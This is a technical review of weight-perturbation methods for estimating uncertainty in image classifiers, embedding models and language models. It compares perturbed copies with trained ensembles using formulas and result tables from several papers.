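Noise would make a better warning if it left predictions alone on familiar images and changed them on unfamiliar ones. Quint (2026), in *Perturb and Correct*, proposes a way to arrange this after training. The method adds random noise to one layer and then refits the next layer to undo the effect on a set of familiar examples. If h(x) is the original list of features for input x, and h̃(x) is the list after the noise, the new weights W and bias b minimise

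$$\sum_{x\in S}\big\|W\tilde h(x)+b-(W_0h(x)+b_0)\big\|^2+\lambda\big(\|W-W_0\|^2+\|b-b_0\|^2\big)$$

W₀ and b₀ are the original values, S is the set of familiar examples, and the penalty λ discourages changes that aren't needed to fit the examples. This is an ordinary least-squares problem with an exact solution, and it needs no labels.

Suppose the next layer adds up two features, each with a weight of 1, and the familiar images only ever activate the first feature. Let the noise make both features 10% larger. The refit lowers the first weight to about 0.91, which restores the original output on familiar images. The examples contain no information about the second weight, so the penalty keeps it at 1:

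| Features | Original output | After noise | After correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar image, (5, 0) | 5 | 5.5 | 5 |
| Unfamiliar image, (0, 2) | 2 | 2.2 | 2.2 |

Before the correction, the output changes more for the familiar image because its features are stronger. Afterwards, only the output for the unfamiliar image changes.

Quint measured this effect directly, but in a simulator rather than on images. The model predicted a four-legged robot's next movement, and the unfamiliar data came from robots that acted at random. The correction suppressed the change in output on familiar data, although the hidden features remained heavily disturbed. The change in output reappeared on the random movements.

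In the simulator, Quint could also test whether uncertainty matched the size of the model's errors. The corrected copies ranked errors on random movements best in seven of 11 environments, and a trained ensemble did so in the other four. For the two-legged HalfCheetah, the rank correlation between uncertainty and error was 0.85 for the corrected copies and 0.10 for the ensemble. For a robot arm called Reacher, it was 0.70 for the copies and 0.85 for the ensemble. But the ensembles had only five members, compared with 50 for the new method. Results for a simulated humanoid were unstable. The AUROC for spotting random movements was 0.84 in one study and 0.34, worse than chance, in another with a different protocol.

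For CIFAR-10, Quint used networks that were right on about 96% of test images. "Near" unfamiliar images came from two other collections of photographs in many categories, and "far" ones included digits, house numbers and textures:

| Method | Accuracy | AUROC, near | AUROC, far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained ensemble, 5 members | 96.6% | 0.911 | 0.946 |
| Corrected noise, 50 members | 95.6% | 0.916 | 0.951 |
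| SWAG | 95.4% | 0.900 | 0.942 |
| Last-layer Laplace | 95.8% | 0.890 | 0.930 |

Corrected noise detected unfamiliar images at least as well as the trained ensemble, although the difference on far out-of-distribution images is within the variation among the three networks tested. Building it took at most 100 seconds after a training run of 8,010 seconds, whereas four more training runs would take about nine hours. But it needs ten times as many members as the trained ensemble at prediction time. SWAG came within about one percentage point of the ensemble. Gillis and Trappenberg say that sampling around a single solution limits SWAG's detection of unfamiliar inputs, but this weakness was small in this test.

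Accuracy is sensitive to the noise scale. Doubling the scale from its chosen value cut accuracy to about 35%, and doubling it again cut accuracy to 10%, the level of random guessing.

Quint's largest test used a vision transformer with 86.6 million parameters, trained on ImageNet. It shows what happens without the correction:

| Method | AUROC, near | AUROC, far |
|---|---|---|
| The network's own confidence | 0.735 | 0.860 |
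| Noise without correction | 0.725 | 0.844 |
| Corrected noise | 0.765 | 0.879 |
| Distance from familiar features | 0.788 | 0.926 |

Uncorrected noise did worse than the original network's confidence, which takes no extra computation. The comparison is somewhat unfair because Quint chose the amount of noise for the corrected version, and less noise might have done better without the correction. The test did not include a trained ensemble.

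The best method in the table uses the Mahalanobis distance instead of an ensemble. This distance is how far an image's features lie from those of familiar images, relative to how much the familiar ones vary. Quint found that unfamiliar images stand out most in directions where familiar images hardly vary, while the corrected copies differ mostly in directions where familiar images vary a lot. Someone who only wants to detect unfamiliar images may therefore do better without perturbation.

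The noise affected only the last block of the transformer, so the 20 copies could share almost all of the computation. They processed 98.4 images a second, compared with 100.4 for the original network.

### Adding noise to a few trained models

Someone with enough compute for a few training runs might add noise to each trained model to imitate a larger ensemble. Wilson and Izmailov's MultiSWAG does this with SWAG noise. It had better likelihood than a plain trained ensemble on corrupted CIFAR-10 images. It was also better calibrated when the corruption was heavy, with ten training runs for each method.

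On inputs like the training data, the noise can be a disadvantage. *On Local Posterior Structure in Deep Ensembles* (2025) ranked five methods on several datasets, including text and molecules, for ensembles of 1 to 20 training runs. SWAG's average rank fell from 1.4–2.2 with one run, depending on the measure, to 3.1–3.2 with 20. With ten or more members, plain trained ensembles ranked highest for both likelihood and ECE. In several cases, ensembles that used SWAG's averaged weights did better without the noise. Noise seems to help most when there are few trained models or the inputs have changed a lot.

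In *Consistent Explanations in the Face of Model Indeterminacy via Ensembling*, Ley, Tang and colleagues (2023) instead wanted explanations that don't depend on chance in training. Two networks that differ only in their random starting weights can both reject a loan application, but the explanations for the two decisions can differ. The researchers trained 1,000 small networks on each of five tables of financial data and identified the five features that mattered most to each prediction. They then built small ensembles from separate sets of networks and counted how often two ensembles had the same top five features, with the same direction of effect.

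On one dataset, about home equity loans, the results with an explanation method called SmoothGrad were:

| Models compared | Same five features and directions |
|---|---|
| Single networks | 6% |
| Ensembles of four networks | 25% |
| The same, with noise added to each network | 43% |
| The same, with noise and with models from low-loss paths between networks | 55% |

Noise made four networks considerably more consistent on this dataset. On another credit dataset, it raised agreement only from 75% to 76%. The noise had to be in the first layer, because perturbing later layers never improved agreement significantly.

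These experiments tested how consistent explanations were, which is separate from all three meanings of reliability. Ley and colleagues used noise to smooth away differences between models, but an uncertainty estimate needs the differences that indicate doubt. Their results also show that consistency can mislead, because explanations could keep growing more alike as the noise increased, even while the models became less accurate.

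## Can perturbation tell which embeddings will fail later tasks?

The members of a classifier ensemble all give probabilities for the same list of classes, so they are easy to compare. Embedding models output lists of numbers, and the same number can mean different things in two separately trained models. Park and colleagues had to work around this before they could use disagreement between models. Their 2024 paper did so with separately trained models, and a later, extended version uses noisy copies of one model instead.

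### What makes an embedding reliable

To use an embedding model h for a new task, people usually keep its weights fixed and train a small model, called a head, on its outputs. Many heads can use the same embedding model. If it places a photo of a fox among photos of dogs, every head receives that faulty embedding, and training the heads on more labelled data may not fix the problem.

Park and colleagues define the reliability of an input's embedding as the average performance on that input over a set T of later tasks:

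$$\text{Reli}(x) = \frac{1}{|T|}\sum_{t \in T} \text{Perf}_t\big(g_{h,t}\circ h,\; x\big)$$

Here g_{h,t} is the best possible head for task t, so a badly trained head doesn't lower the embedding's score. The model h is drawn at random from a set of models that share a training method. Perf can be the negative Brier score, which rewards accurate probabilities, or the negative entropy of the prediction, which rewards confidence whether or not it is right.

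Computing Reli requires labels for the later tasks. A developer who releases an embedding model rarely has them, because the tasks don't exist yet or the data are private. The practical aim is a score that can be computed from the embeddings alone and ranks inputs in nearly the same order as Reli. Kendall's τ measures how closely the two rankings agree.

### Why the variance of embeddings misleads

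The obvious score, the variance of an input's embedding across the members, fails because it can be large even when the members' embedding spaces differ only by a rotation. Suppose one model places cats at (1, 0) and dogs at (0, 1), while another, trained from a different random start, places cats at (0, 1) and dogs at (−1, 0), which is the first space rotated by 90 degrees. A cat photo's embedding has a variance of 0.5 across the two models, which looks like serious disagreement. But a head trained on either model can separate cats from dogs equally well, since it learns its boundary in that model's own space.

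Park and colleagues prove a general version. If the embeddings lie in a space of diameter D, then for any variance below (D/2)², they can construct models whose embeddings of an input have that variance but whose best heads give identical predictions on every task. The reverse failure is also possible, because two models can give a photo the same coordinates even though those coordinates lie among the dogs in one model's space and among the cats in the other's.

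Variance also failed to predict reliability in their experiments. Across ten ResNet-18 models trained separately with SimCLR on CIFAR-10, the correlation (τ) between low variance and Brier-based reliability was −0.05 when they scaled all embeddings to the same length. Without scaling, it was −0.27, so inputs with more variance tended to be more reliable. They suggest that reliable inputs tend to have longer embeddings, which lie farther from the origin and therefore farther apart.

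The senior author, Navid Azizan, says in MIT News that foundation models are harder to assess because "their abstract representations are difficult to compare". *Great Models Think Alike*, by Deng, Xiong and Hooi, faced the same problem in comparing a classifier's internal features with those of a foundation model, and also solved it by comparing neighbours instead of coordinates.

### Neighbourhood consistency

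Turning a space doesn't change which points are close together. Park and colleagues therefore choose a fixed set of reference inputs, usually a sample of the pretraining data, and embed them with every member. For a new input x, they list the k reference inputs nearest to x in each member's space. The neighbourhood consistency of x measures how much these lists overlap:

$$\text{NC}_k(x) = \frac{1}{M^2}\sum_{i<j}\text{Sim}\big(N_i(x),\,N_j(x)\big), \qquad \text{Sim}(A,B)=\frac{|A\cap B|}{|A\cup B|}$$

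N_i(x) is member i's list, M is the number of members, and Sim is the Jaccard similarity, the number of shared items divided by the number of distinct items in the two lists. Here is an example with three members and k = 3:

| New photo | Member A's list | Member B's list | Member C's list | NC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truck | truck 1, truck 2, truck 3 | truck 1, truck 2, truck 3 | truck 1, truck 2, truck 3 | 0.333 |
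| Fox | fox 1, fox 2, dog 1 | fox 1, fox 2, cat 1 | fox 1, cat 1, cat 2 | 0.133 |

For the fox, A and B share two of four distinct photos (0.5), A and C share one of five (0.2), and B and C share two of four (0.5). These add up to 1.2, and dividing by 9 gives 0.133. The formula divides by M² rather than by the number of pairs, so the highest possible score is 0.333 for three members and 0.45 for ten, but this doesn't affect the ranking.

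The choice of similarity measure can change the order in which inputs are ranked. Park and colleagues state that dividing the number of shared items by the list length k would give the same order as Jaccard similarity. That is true for two members but not always for more. Suppose there are three members, each with a list of 100 items. For one photo, two members have identical lists and the third shares nothing with them, so the average similarity is 0.333 by either measure. For another photo, every pair of lists shares 34 items, so the average is 0.34 when dividing by k but only 0.205 by Jaccard. Jaccard similarity favours inputs on which some members agree very closely.

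The experiments used 5,000 reference images and k = 100. A very short list of neighbours may contain no reliable one, while a very long list includes images that have little to do with the input. When the researchers varied k from 1 to 1,000, the correlation with reliability rose and then fell, peaking around 100.

### From shared neighbours to stable predictions

A theorem in the paper connects shared neighbours to later tasks. Suppose some reference input x_r lies within a distance ε of x in every member's space. Suppose also that no head is too steep: if two embeddings are a distance d apart, the head's outputs for them differ by at most L·d. If the heads' predictions for x_r have variance σ_r² across the members, then

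$$\mathrm{Var}_i\big[g_i(h_i(x))\big] \le \big(\sqrt{2}\,L\,\varepsilon+\sigma_r\big)^2$$

(σ_r is unrelated to the noise scale σ.) Within each member's space, x is close to the reference input x_r, so that member's head gives them nearly the same prediction. The predictions for x_r are close together across members, so the predictions for x must be too. This argument doesn't require comparing coordinates across spaces.

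With L = 1, ε = 0.1 and σ_r = 0.05, the standard deviation of the predictions for x is at most 0.19. The factor √2 comes from comparing the members in pairs and isn't needed. Each member's prediction for x differs from its prediction for x_r by at most Lε, and the standard deviation of a sum is never more than the sum of the standard deviations, so the bound can be reduced to Lε + σ_r, or 0.15 in this example.

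The theorem concerns whether the heads agree, but reliability depends on how well they perform. If every head mistakes the reference fox for a dog, σ_r is 0 and the bound is small, but the heads will probably make the same mistake on the new fox.

A low score is a sound warning only if the converse also holds, so that an input without a consistent neighbour is unreliable. The extended version proves that such an input is either unreliable or unlike the reference data. But the proof assumes that heads never shrink the distance between two embeddings by more than a fixed factor. A linear head that reduces hundreds of numbers to one or a few scores violates this assumption, because it gives some widely separated embeddings the same output. The experiments used heads of this kind, which the proof does not cover, so only the measurements support treating low scores as a warning.

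### Replacing the trained models with noisy copies

The perturbed version of the score uses the same formula, but its members are ten copies of one trained model. It makes each copy by adding noise of the same scale σ to all the weights, as PEP does. Each copy embeds the reference images and the new input, and the score again measures how much their lists of neighbours overlap.

The theorem carries over with slightly different assumptions. The anchor no longer has to be within ε of the input in every copy, as long as the fourth powers of the distance and of the heads' steepness are small enough on average. But the theorem now bounds only the variance among heads built on noisy copies of one model, which can be much smaller than the variance across separate training runs.

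PEP chooses σ with labelled examples, which aren't available here. Park and colleagues instead choose the σ that maximizes the standard deviation of the reference images' scores. Without noise, all ten copies have identical lists and every input gets the top score. With extreme noise, the lists become random. Two random lists of 100 out of 5,000 share about two images, a similarity of 0.01, so every input gets nearly the lowest score. At intermediate noise levels, some inputs keep their neighbours and others lose them, so the scores spread out.

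The rule needs little compute compared with training: testing each value of σ on ten copies and 5,000 reference images takes 50,000 forward passes. A wide spread shows that the noise separates some inputs from others, but not necessarily the reliable from the unreliable. The researchers checked this on their own models and found that the spread and the correlation with reliability peaked at similar values of σ.

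Perturbed copies also weaken the argument against using variance. Separately trained models can have embedding spaces that are arbitrarily rotated relative to one another, but copies with a little noise start from the same space and should stay roughly aligned. The variance of their embeddings might then be informative, and computing it would require no reference images. The extended version doesn't test this. It compares the perturbed score with two single-model baselines, described below.

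### How the experiments worked

The researchers pretrained ResNet-18 and ResNet-50, image networks of 18 and 50 layers, using three methods that need no labels. SimCLR and MoCo make two altered versions of each photo, such as different crops, and train the network to give them similar embeddings that differ from those of other photos. BYOL also makes two versions, but trains the network to predict from one version the embedding that a slowly changing copy of the network gives the other. For each combination of method, network and dataset, the trained ensemble consisted of ten runs with different random seeds.

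In the in-distribution tests, pretraining and later tasks used the same dataset, either CIFAR-10 or CIFAR-100. In the transfer tests, pretraining used TinyImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet, and the later tasks used CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 or STL-10, another ten-class photo dataset. Most results use binary tasks, in which a linear head distinguishes between two classes. CIFAR-10 has 45 such pairs, and each photo counts in the nine that include its class.

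The baselines were the distance from an input to its nearest reference image and the norm (length) of the input's embedding. A short distance or a large norm should indicate reliability. Both baselines need only one model, but in the trained-ensemble tests the researchers averaged them over all ten.

With trained ensembles, neighbourhood consistency correlated positively with reliability in all 60 combinations of method, network, dataset and performance measure, and its correlation was usually the highest. For SimCLR with ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, its τ with Brier-based reliability was 0.326, compared with 0.254 for distance and 0.243 for the norm. Distance correlated negatively with reliability for many of the BYOL models. Ten-member ensembles gave better results than smaller ones, but even two members generally beat the baselines. A developer who can do one extra training run therefore has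 an alternative to perturbation that takes much less compute than ten runs.

Park and colleagues also used trained ensembles to decide which of the three pretraining methods would work best for a given input. For ResNet-50 models transferred to CIFAR-10, τ between the rankings by neighbourhood consistency and by Brier score was 0.51. For ResNet-18 it was 0.46, but the variance of the embeddings, which had been almost useless for ranking inputs, reached 0.73. They suggest that the error from misaligned spaces is about the same size for models with the same design, so it cancels when comparing those models.

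### Perturbed copies against trained ensembles

These are the values of τ with Brier-based reliability for binary tasks from the pretraining dataset:

| Models | CIFAR-10, trained | CIFAR-10, perturbed | CIFAR-100, trained | CIFAR-100, perturbed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimCLR, ResNet-18 | 0.326 | 0.278 | 0.259 | 0.172 |
| SimCLR, ResNet-50 | 0.321 | 0.253 | 0.252 | 0.195 |
| BYOL, ResNet-18 | 0.183 | 0.136 | 0.175 | 0.136 |
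| BYOL, ResNet-50 | 0.213 | 0.176 | 0.173 | 0.123 |
| MoCo, ResNet-18 | 0.365 | 0.316 | 0.313 | 0.256 |
| MoCo, ResNet-50 | 0.324 | 0.275 | 0.223 | 0.200 |

If there are no ties, a τ of 0.278 means the score orders about 64% of photo pairs correctly, since (1 + 0.278)/2 = 0.639. The trained ensemble's 0.326 corresponds to 66%, and guessing would get 50%. Both scores are informative, but neither is accurate enough for a user to trust its ranking of any particular pair.

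Perturbed copies had a lower correlation than trained ensembles in all 12 comparisons in the table and in the other 12, which measure reliability by entropy. Over all 24, the average τ was 0.25 for perturbed copies and 0.30 for trained ensembles.

The transfer results look different. These are the Brier-based values for binary tasks, averaged over the three target datasets:

| Models | Trained | Perturbed |
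|---|---|---|
| SimCLR, ResNet-18 | 0.138 | 0.154 |
| SimCLR, ResNet-50 | 0.106 | 0.116 |
| BYOL, ResNet-18 | 0.106 | 0.098 |
| BYOL, ResNet-50 | 0.080 | 0.132 |
| MoCo, ResNet-18 | 0.141 | 0.161 |
| MoCo, ResNet-50 | 0.143 | 0.141 |

Perturbation had the higher correlation in 30 of 36 comparisons, including those that used entropy. But the correlations are low for both methods. Perturbation's average of 0.13 means that it put about 57% of pairs in the right order, compared with 56% for trained ensembles. When each task is to choose among all the classes at once, both methods average 0.086 on the Brier measure.

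### Do the two scores track each other?

The tables don't show that noisy copies reproduce most of what a trained ensemble measures, because the two scores predict different things. The trained ensemble's score predicts the average performance of its ten models, while the perturbed score predicts the performance of the single model that supplied the copies. One model's errors are more erratic than the average of ten, so the perturbed score's target may be harder to predict.

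The extended version reports the baselines both ways for multi-class tasks, which gives a rough idea of how much this matters. The table below averages the in-distribution Brier results for SimCLR and MoCo. It leaves out BYOL, where the correlation for distance changes sign.

| Score | Ten models, average performance | One model, its own performance | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Norm | 0.174 | 0.155 | 0.018 |
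| Distance | 0.201 | 0.177 | 0.025 |
| Neighbourhood consistency | 0.269 (trained) | 0.217 (perturbed) | 0.052 |

The correlations for the norm and the distance also fell, although neither score involves noise. Going from ten models to one could therefore explain between a third and a half of the drop in neighbourhood consistency's correlation, and replacing separately trained models with noisy copies could explain the rest. This is only an estimate, because using one model instead of ten may not affect every score equally.

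Even with a shared target, two scores with similar correlations could rank inputs differently. Suppose one score orders 66.3% of pairs correctly and another 63.9%. They agree on 97.6% of pairs (τ = 0.95) if their mistakes overlap as much as possible, but on only 30.2% (τ = −0.40) if they never get the same pair wrong. The results for SimCLR on CIFAR-10 are consistent with any τ in this range.

The direct test would compute τ between the trained and perturbed scores for the same inputs, but the extended version doesn't report this, even in its appendices. The researchers had the models to do it, and the 2024 version used trained ensembles to predict the reliability of individual models, which would give both scores the same target. Without this comparison, the study supports using perturbation to predict performance on later tasks, but doesn't show that it reproduces the trained ensemble's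 scores.

### Where a simpler score wins

For ResNet-50 models trained with MoCo, measuring one embedding often worked better than comparing ten noisy copies. These are the results for single models on multi-class tasks from the pretraining dataset:

| Score | CIFAR-10, entropy | CIFAR-10, Brier | CIFAR-100, entropy | CIFAR-100, Brier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perturbed copies | 0.296 | 0.251 | 0.228 | 0.159 |
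| Distance to nearest reference | 0.321 | 0.285 | 0.210 | 0.165 |
| Norm of the embedding | 0.347 | 0.282 | 0.278 | 0.120 |

The norm best predicted confidence, while distance best predicted accuracy. In transfer from TinyImageNet to CIFAR-10 with the same kind of model, the norm's τ with Brier-based reliability was 0.163, compared with 0.087 for the perturbed score. The norm requires one forward pass and no reference images. Park and colleagues suggest that it does well in transfer because it detects out-of-distribution inputs well, and these are more likely to be unreliable.

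Perturbation was steadier than distance or the norm. Across all single-model results for multi-class tasks from the pretraining dataset, the average τ on the Brier measure was 0.165 for perturbation, 0.121 for distance and 0.112 for the norm. In transfer, the averages were 0.086 for perturbation, 0.003 for distance and 0.058 for the norm. A developer who can't check a score against real tasks has reason to prefer one that rarely fails badly, though the norm would be worth calculating too, since it takes almost no compute.

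### Confidence is easier to predict than accuracy

The gap between the two performance measures was widest for ResNet-50 models trained with BYOL. The table gives the perturbed score's τ on multi-class tasks:

| Pretraining and task data | With confidence (entropy) | With accuracy (Brier) |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 for both | 0.441 | 0.093 |
| CIFAR-100 for both | 0.547 | 0.017 |
| TinyImageNet, then CIFAR-10 | 0.501 | 0.105 |
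| TinyImageNet, then CIFAR-100 | 0.556 | 0.009 |
| TinyImageNet, then STL-10 | 0.401 | 0.024 |

On CIFAR-100, the score predicted the later classifier's confidence well, and its correlation with entropy was among the method's best. But it barely predicted how accurate the classifier's probabilities were. The τ for that was 0.017, which corresponds to 51% of pairs in the right order, and it varied by more than 0.017 between models.

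The trained ensembles show the same pattern, so noise isn't the main cause. For the same models on CIFAR-100, the ensembles' τ was 0.439 with confidence and 0.067 with accuracy. A stable neighbourhood seems to make a later classifier confident, whether or not its predictions are right. This makes a high correlation with entropy less useful, because once the later classifier exists, its own probabilities show its confidence.

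### Choosing σ and shaping the noise

Choosing the best σ for each task from the actual results, which a real user couldn't do, shows how much the spread rule loses. For SimCLR with ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, this raised the Brier-based τ only from 0.278 to 0.286. Across the 24 in-distribution comparisons for binary tasks, it raised the average from 0.247 to 0.268, closing about two-fifths of the gap to the trained ensembles. Some losses were larger. For example, for BYOL with ResNet-18 transferred to STL-10, the rule's σ gave 0.038 and the best σ gave 0.090.

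The shape of the noise also mattered. In additional tests with SimCLR, the researchers computed how the training loss on each of 400 examples changed with the weights. These gradients define the directions in which a small step changes the loss on those examples. They tried three alternatives to equal noise:

- noise only along these gradients
- noise only at right angles to them
- noise on every weight, but less on the weights to which the loss is most sensitive

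All had the same overall size for a given σ, and the spread rule chose σ for each. These are the average values of τ with Brier-based reliability for binary tasks:

| Members | Same dataset, ResNet-18 | Same dataset, ResNet-50 | Transfer, ResNet-18 | Transfer, ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal noise | 0.225 | 0.224 | 0.154 | 0.116 |
| Along the gradients | 0.249 | 0.255 | 0.141 | 0.141 |
| At right angles to the gradients | 0.220 | 0.200 | 0.148 | 0.117 |
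| Less noise on sensitive weights | 0.201 | 0.179 | 0.145 | 0.070 |
| Separately trained models | 0.293 | 0.286 | 0.138 | 0.106 |

On tasks from the pretraining dataset, noise along the gradients closed between a third and a half of the gap to the trained ensemble. Gradient noise is very different from equal noise, which has only about 0.6% of its length in the space spanned by 400 gradients because ResNet-18 has about 11 million weights.

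Noise that avoided sensitive weights did worst in three of the four columns, even though the Laplace approximation follows the same principle, adding less noise where the loss is more sensitive. This may be because the Laplace approximation is meant to sample plausible weights, while this test only measures which inputs lose their neighbours first. Disturbing what the model relies on most may reveal those inputs more quickly than random changes, most of which have little effect.

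Park and colleagues draw a similar conclusion for transfer, but their results support it only for ResNet-50. On ResNet-18, noise along the gradients did worse than equal noise on all three target datasets. The spread rule explains this, because with the best σ for each task, gradient noise would have averaged 0.167, ahead of 0.157 for equal noise. Gradient noise also requires the training loss and examples to compute it on.

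### How far the results reach

All of these models are small. ResNet-50 has about 24 million weights, and the researchers could pretrain their models on a single graphics processor. Every later task involved sorting small photographs into labelled categories, but embedding models also support search, object detection and text analysis, where a disturbed neighbourhood could matter more or less than it does here.

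Larger models may respond differently to noise, since copies of the larger classifiers in Nam and Lee's rounding tests disagreed much less. The spread rule adjusts the noise until the scores separate, so it could compensate with a larger σ. A test on small networks can't show whether the inputs that then lose their neighbours are still the unreliable ones. The method also needs reference data similar to the model's training data, and users of a published model often lack such data.

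## How well does perturbation flag errors in language models and robot policies?

A language model may write hundreds of tokens before it reaches an answer, and a robot policy may command hundreds of small movements before it drops a cup. Copies of such a model with slightly perturbed weights can differ at every step, and most of these differences are harmless. To flag errors, researchers have to combine many small disagreements into one score and separate the effect of the changed weights from the randomness these models use to generate outputs.

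### One score for many tokens

A multiple-choice question needs only one token, the letter of the answer, so the mutual information between noisy copies works as it does for an image classifier. A worked solution to a mathematics problem is harder to score. One could ask how uncertain the model is over all possible solutions, but nobody can list them all. The chain rule for entropy offers a way around this:

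$$H(y \mid x) = \mathbb{E}_{y}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T} H\big(p(\cdot \mid y_{<t},\, x)\big)\right]$$

Here x is the question, y is a response of T tokens, and y_{<t} is the text before token t. If the model samples one response, the sum of the entropies at its tokens is an unbiased estimate of the entropy over all responses. *TokUR* (Zhang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) scores responses this way, computing total entropy, mean member entropy and mutual information at each token and summing each over the response.

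The estimate for a question is an average over the responses the model might give, so a low score doesn't guarantee that a particular response is correct. The score also grows with response length because it sums disagreement over tokens. At an average disagreement of 0.01 nats per token, a 300-token solution scores 3 and a 100-token solution scores 1.

Random sampling can also make the copies' outputs differ. Chatbots usually pick each token at random according to its probability, so even one unchanged model can give different answers to the same question. If every noisy copy wrote its own answer, the differences would reflect both this randomness and the noise, and after the first differing token the copies would be continuing different texts. Zhang and colleagues avoid this by letting the original model write the response and using the noisy copies only to assign probabilities to the tokens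 in that response. For robot policies that turn random numbers into movements, Lee and Har give every copy the same random numbers (*Perturbation-Based Epistemic Uncertainty for Failure Detection in Vision-Language-Action Models*, 2026).

### As much noise as an adapter tolerates

*Training-Free Bayesianization for Low-Rank Adapters of Large Language Models* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2024) tested perturbation on one-token answers. Its method, TFB, adds noise to a language model already fine-tuned with LoRA, but only to the LoRA weights.

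LoRA changes a weight matrix by a product of two thin matrices, BA. Adding equal noise to A would disturb the model unevenly, because B stretches some directions more than others. TFB therefore splits B into U diag(d) Vᵀ, where the columns of U are directions at right angles to one another and each d_i is the amount of stretch along one of them. It rewrites the product as

$$BA = \big(U\,\mathrm{diag}(d)\big)\big(V^\top A\big)$$

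and gives row i of VᵀA noise with standard deviation σ/d_i. If two directions have stretches of 2 and 0.5 and σ is 0.01, their rows get noise of 0.005 and 0.02. After the stretching, both contribute noise of 0.01 to the full weight matrix.

TFB chooses the largest σ that keeps the model's performance on a set of examples within a tolerance. In the main experiments, the negative log-likelihood on training examples could change by up to 0.3%. Shi and colleagues also tried a tolerance of 1% in accuracy. If there are no labels, the original model's answers can be used instead. PEP's rule would tend to choose almost no noise here, because noise usually doesn't improve the likelihood of examples that the adapter already fits closely.

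Shi and colleagues prove that, if the loss curves upwards near σ = 0, maximising the noise within some tolerance gives the same σ as a form of Bayesian approximation that trades fit against closeness to a prior. The theorem doesn't specify the right tolerance, which depends on the adapter. For example, an overfitted adapter can take more noise.

They fine-tuned Llama 3.1, a language model with 8 billion parameters, on several sets of multiple-choice questions, then averaged the predictions of ten noisy copies. Unusually for work on language models, the comparison included an ensemble of separately trained LoRA adapters. The last two rows test the adapters trained on OpenBookQA, a set of elementary science questions, on different questions:

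| Test questions | NLL, one adapter | NLL, TFB | NLL, adapter ensemble | ECE, one adapter | ECE, TFB | ECE, adapter ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | 1.20 | 0.85 | 0.80 | 16.4% | 11.6% | 13.5% |
| ARC-Easy | 0.46 | 0.33 | 0.38 | 7.0% | 5.1% | 6.6% |
| WinoGrande (medium) | 0.68 | 0.53 | 0.55 | 13.8% | 10.0% | 11.2% |
| OpenBookQA | 0.61 | 0.46 | 0.45 | 9.8% | 7.2% | 8.2% |
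| OpenBookQA to ARC-Challenge | 1.07 | 0.66 | 0.72 | 14.5% | 6.5% | 11.4% |
| OpenBookQA to college chemistry | 1.91 | 1.39 | 1.40 | 32.5% | 14.6% | 18.9% |

Noise on one adapter matched the adapter ensemble's likelihood and gave better calibration in all six rows. PEP's results against trained ensembles of image classifiers were much worse. But the adapter ensemble was a weaker baseline, because its members shared every pretrained weight and differed only in the small fine-tuned part. The single adapters were also badly overconfident after five passes through the training data, and noise helps most when a model is overconfident. Temperature scaling did as well as PEP or better on overconfident image classifiers, but the main comparison doesn't include it.

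All of these scores measure the averaged forecast, so they support using TFB for calibration but don't show how useful it is for detecting errors. They also don't show whether noisy adapters disagree on the same questions as separately trained adapters do.

The search for σ used 500 training examples and at most five rounds. On BoolQ, a set of about 10,000 yes-or-no questions, the search took 908 seconds on one GPU with large batches, compared with 6,489 seconds for fine-tuning. On a training set of about 600 examples, the search took longer than fine-tuning. Each prediction then needs ten forward passes.

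### Finding wrong solutions to mathematics problems

TokUR, the method of Zhang and colleagues, applies low-rank noise to whole solutions. It perturbs the query and key matrices, which determine how much attention each token pays to earlier ones, in every layer. Each matrix W₀ becomes

$$W = W_0 + U'\varepsilon^\top$$

where U′ holds the matrix's few strongest output directions and ε is a thin matrix of random numbers with standard deviation σ. Hamidieh and colleagues did the reverse when they perturbed a language model, leaving the main components alone and adding noise to the rest.

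TokUR draws new weights for every token. In an ordinary Bayesian average, each copy of the model would keep its weights for the whole response, and copies that gave the earlier tokens a low probability would count less at later ones. Redrawing the weights avoids having to track those probabilities, but it also means that no single altered model scores the whole response.

The main tests used GSM8K (school arithmetic), MATH500 (competition problems) and DeepScaleR (harder problems from several sources). Two of the baselines, Self-Certainty and DeepConf, use only the model's own token probabilities. The degree score samples several responses and measures how well they support one another. The table gives the AUROC for separating right solutions from wrong ones, for Llama models with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters:

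| Score | MATH500, 1B | MATH500, 8B | GSM8K, 1B | GSM8K, 8B | DeepScaleR, 1B | DeepScaleR, 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predictive entropy | 0.571 | 0.580 | 0.712 | 0.740 | 0.561 | 0.559 |
| Degree score (sampling) | 0.606 | 0.586 | 0.666 | 0.672 | 0.569 | 0.591 |
| Self-Certainty | 0.712 | 0.764 | 0.734 | 0.806 | 0.719 | 0.767 |
| DeepConf | 0.718 | 0.719 | 0.757 | 0.833 | 0.717 | 0.731 |
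| TokUR, mean member entropy | 0.806 | 0.824 | 0.750 | 0.810 | 0.835 | 0.853 |
| TokUR, mutual information | 0.797 | 0.829 | 0.718 | 0.783 | 0.829 | 0.849 |

TokUR clearly outperformed DeepConf on the two harder sets but did slightly worse on GSM8K. On MATH500, the smaller model solved 25.6% of the problems. Among the half of its solutions that TokUR scored as most certain, 44.7% were correct, compared with 39.9% for DeepConf. A perfect ranking would have reached 51.2%.

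The table also gives a reason to doubt that the noise is responsible. Mean member entropy ignores whether the copies disagree, yet it did about as well as mutual information on the harder sets and better on GSM8K. Small noise should leave this average close to the original model's own entropy, which can be computed without copies. The large gap between mean member entropy and the predictive-entropy baseline therefore probably comes mostly from how the two scores are computed, and summing over tokens may be part of the difference. If wrong solutions tend to be longer, a score that grows with length will flag them even if it doesn't measure doubt at any particular step. Comparing TokUR with the summed token entropies of the unperturbed model would settle this.

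An uncertainty score could also seem to flag errors when it only tracks how hard the questions are. Zhang and colleagues sorted 5,500 problems into 11 levels by how many of ten attempts another model failed. Wrong solutions had higher uncertainty than right ones at every level, so the scores reflect more than difficulty. But AUROC fell as problems got harder, particularly when the other model had failed seven to nine times.

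The scores also improved accuracy slightly. With 256 solutions to each MATH500 problem, the larger model answered 65.3% correctly when mutual information guided the vote, compared with 64.3% when DeepConf did.

Outside mathematics, TokUR reached an AUROC of about 0.71 on logic puzzles about who lives in which house, where the other token-probability scores were below 0.5. On programming problems, DeepConf did as well as TokUR. TokUR's scores help identify wrong solutions, but none of the main comparisons includes a trained ensemble, and the study provides no evidence that separately trained models would produce the same scores.

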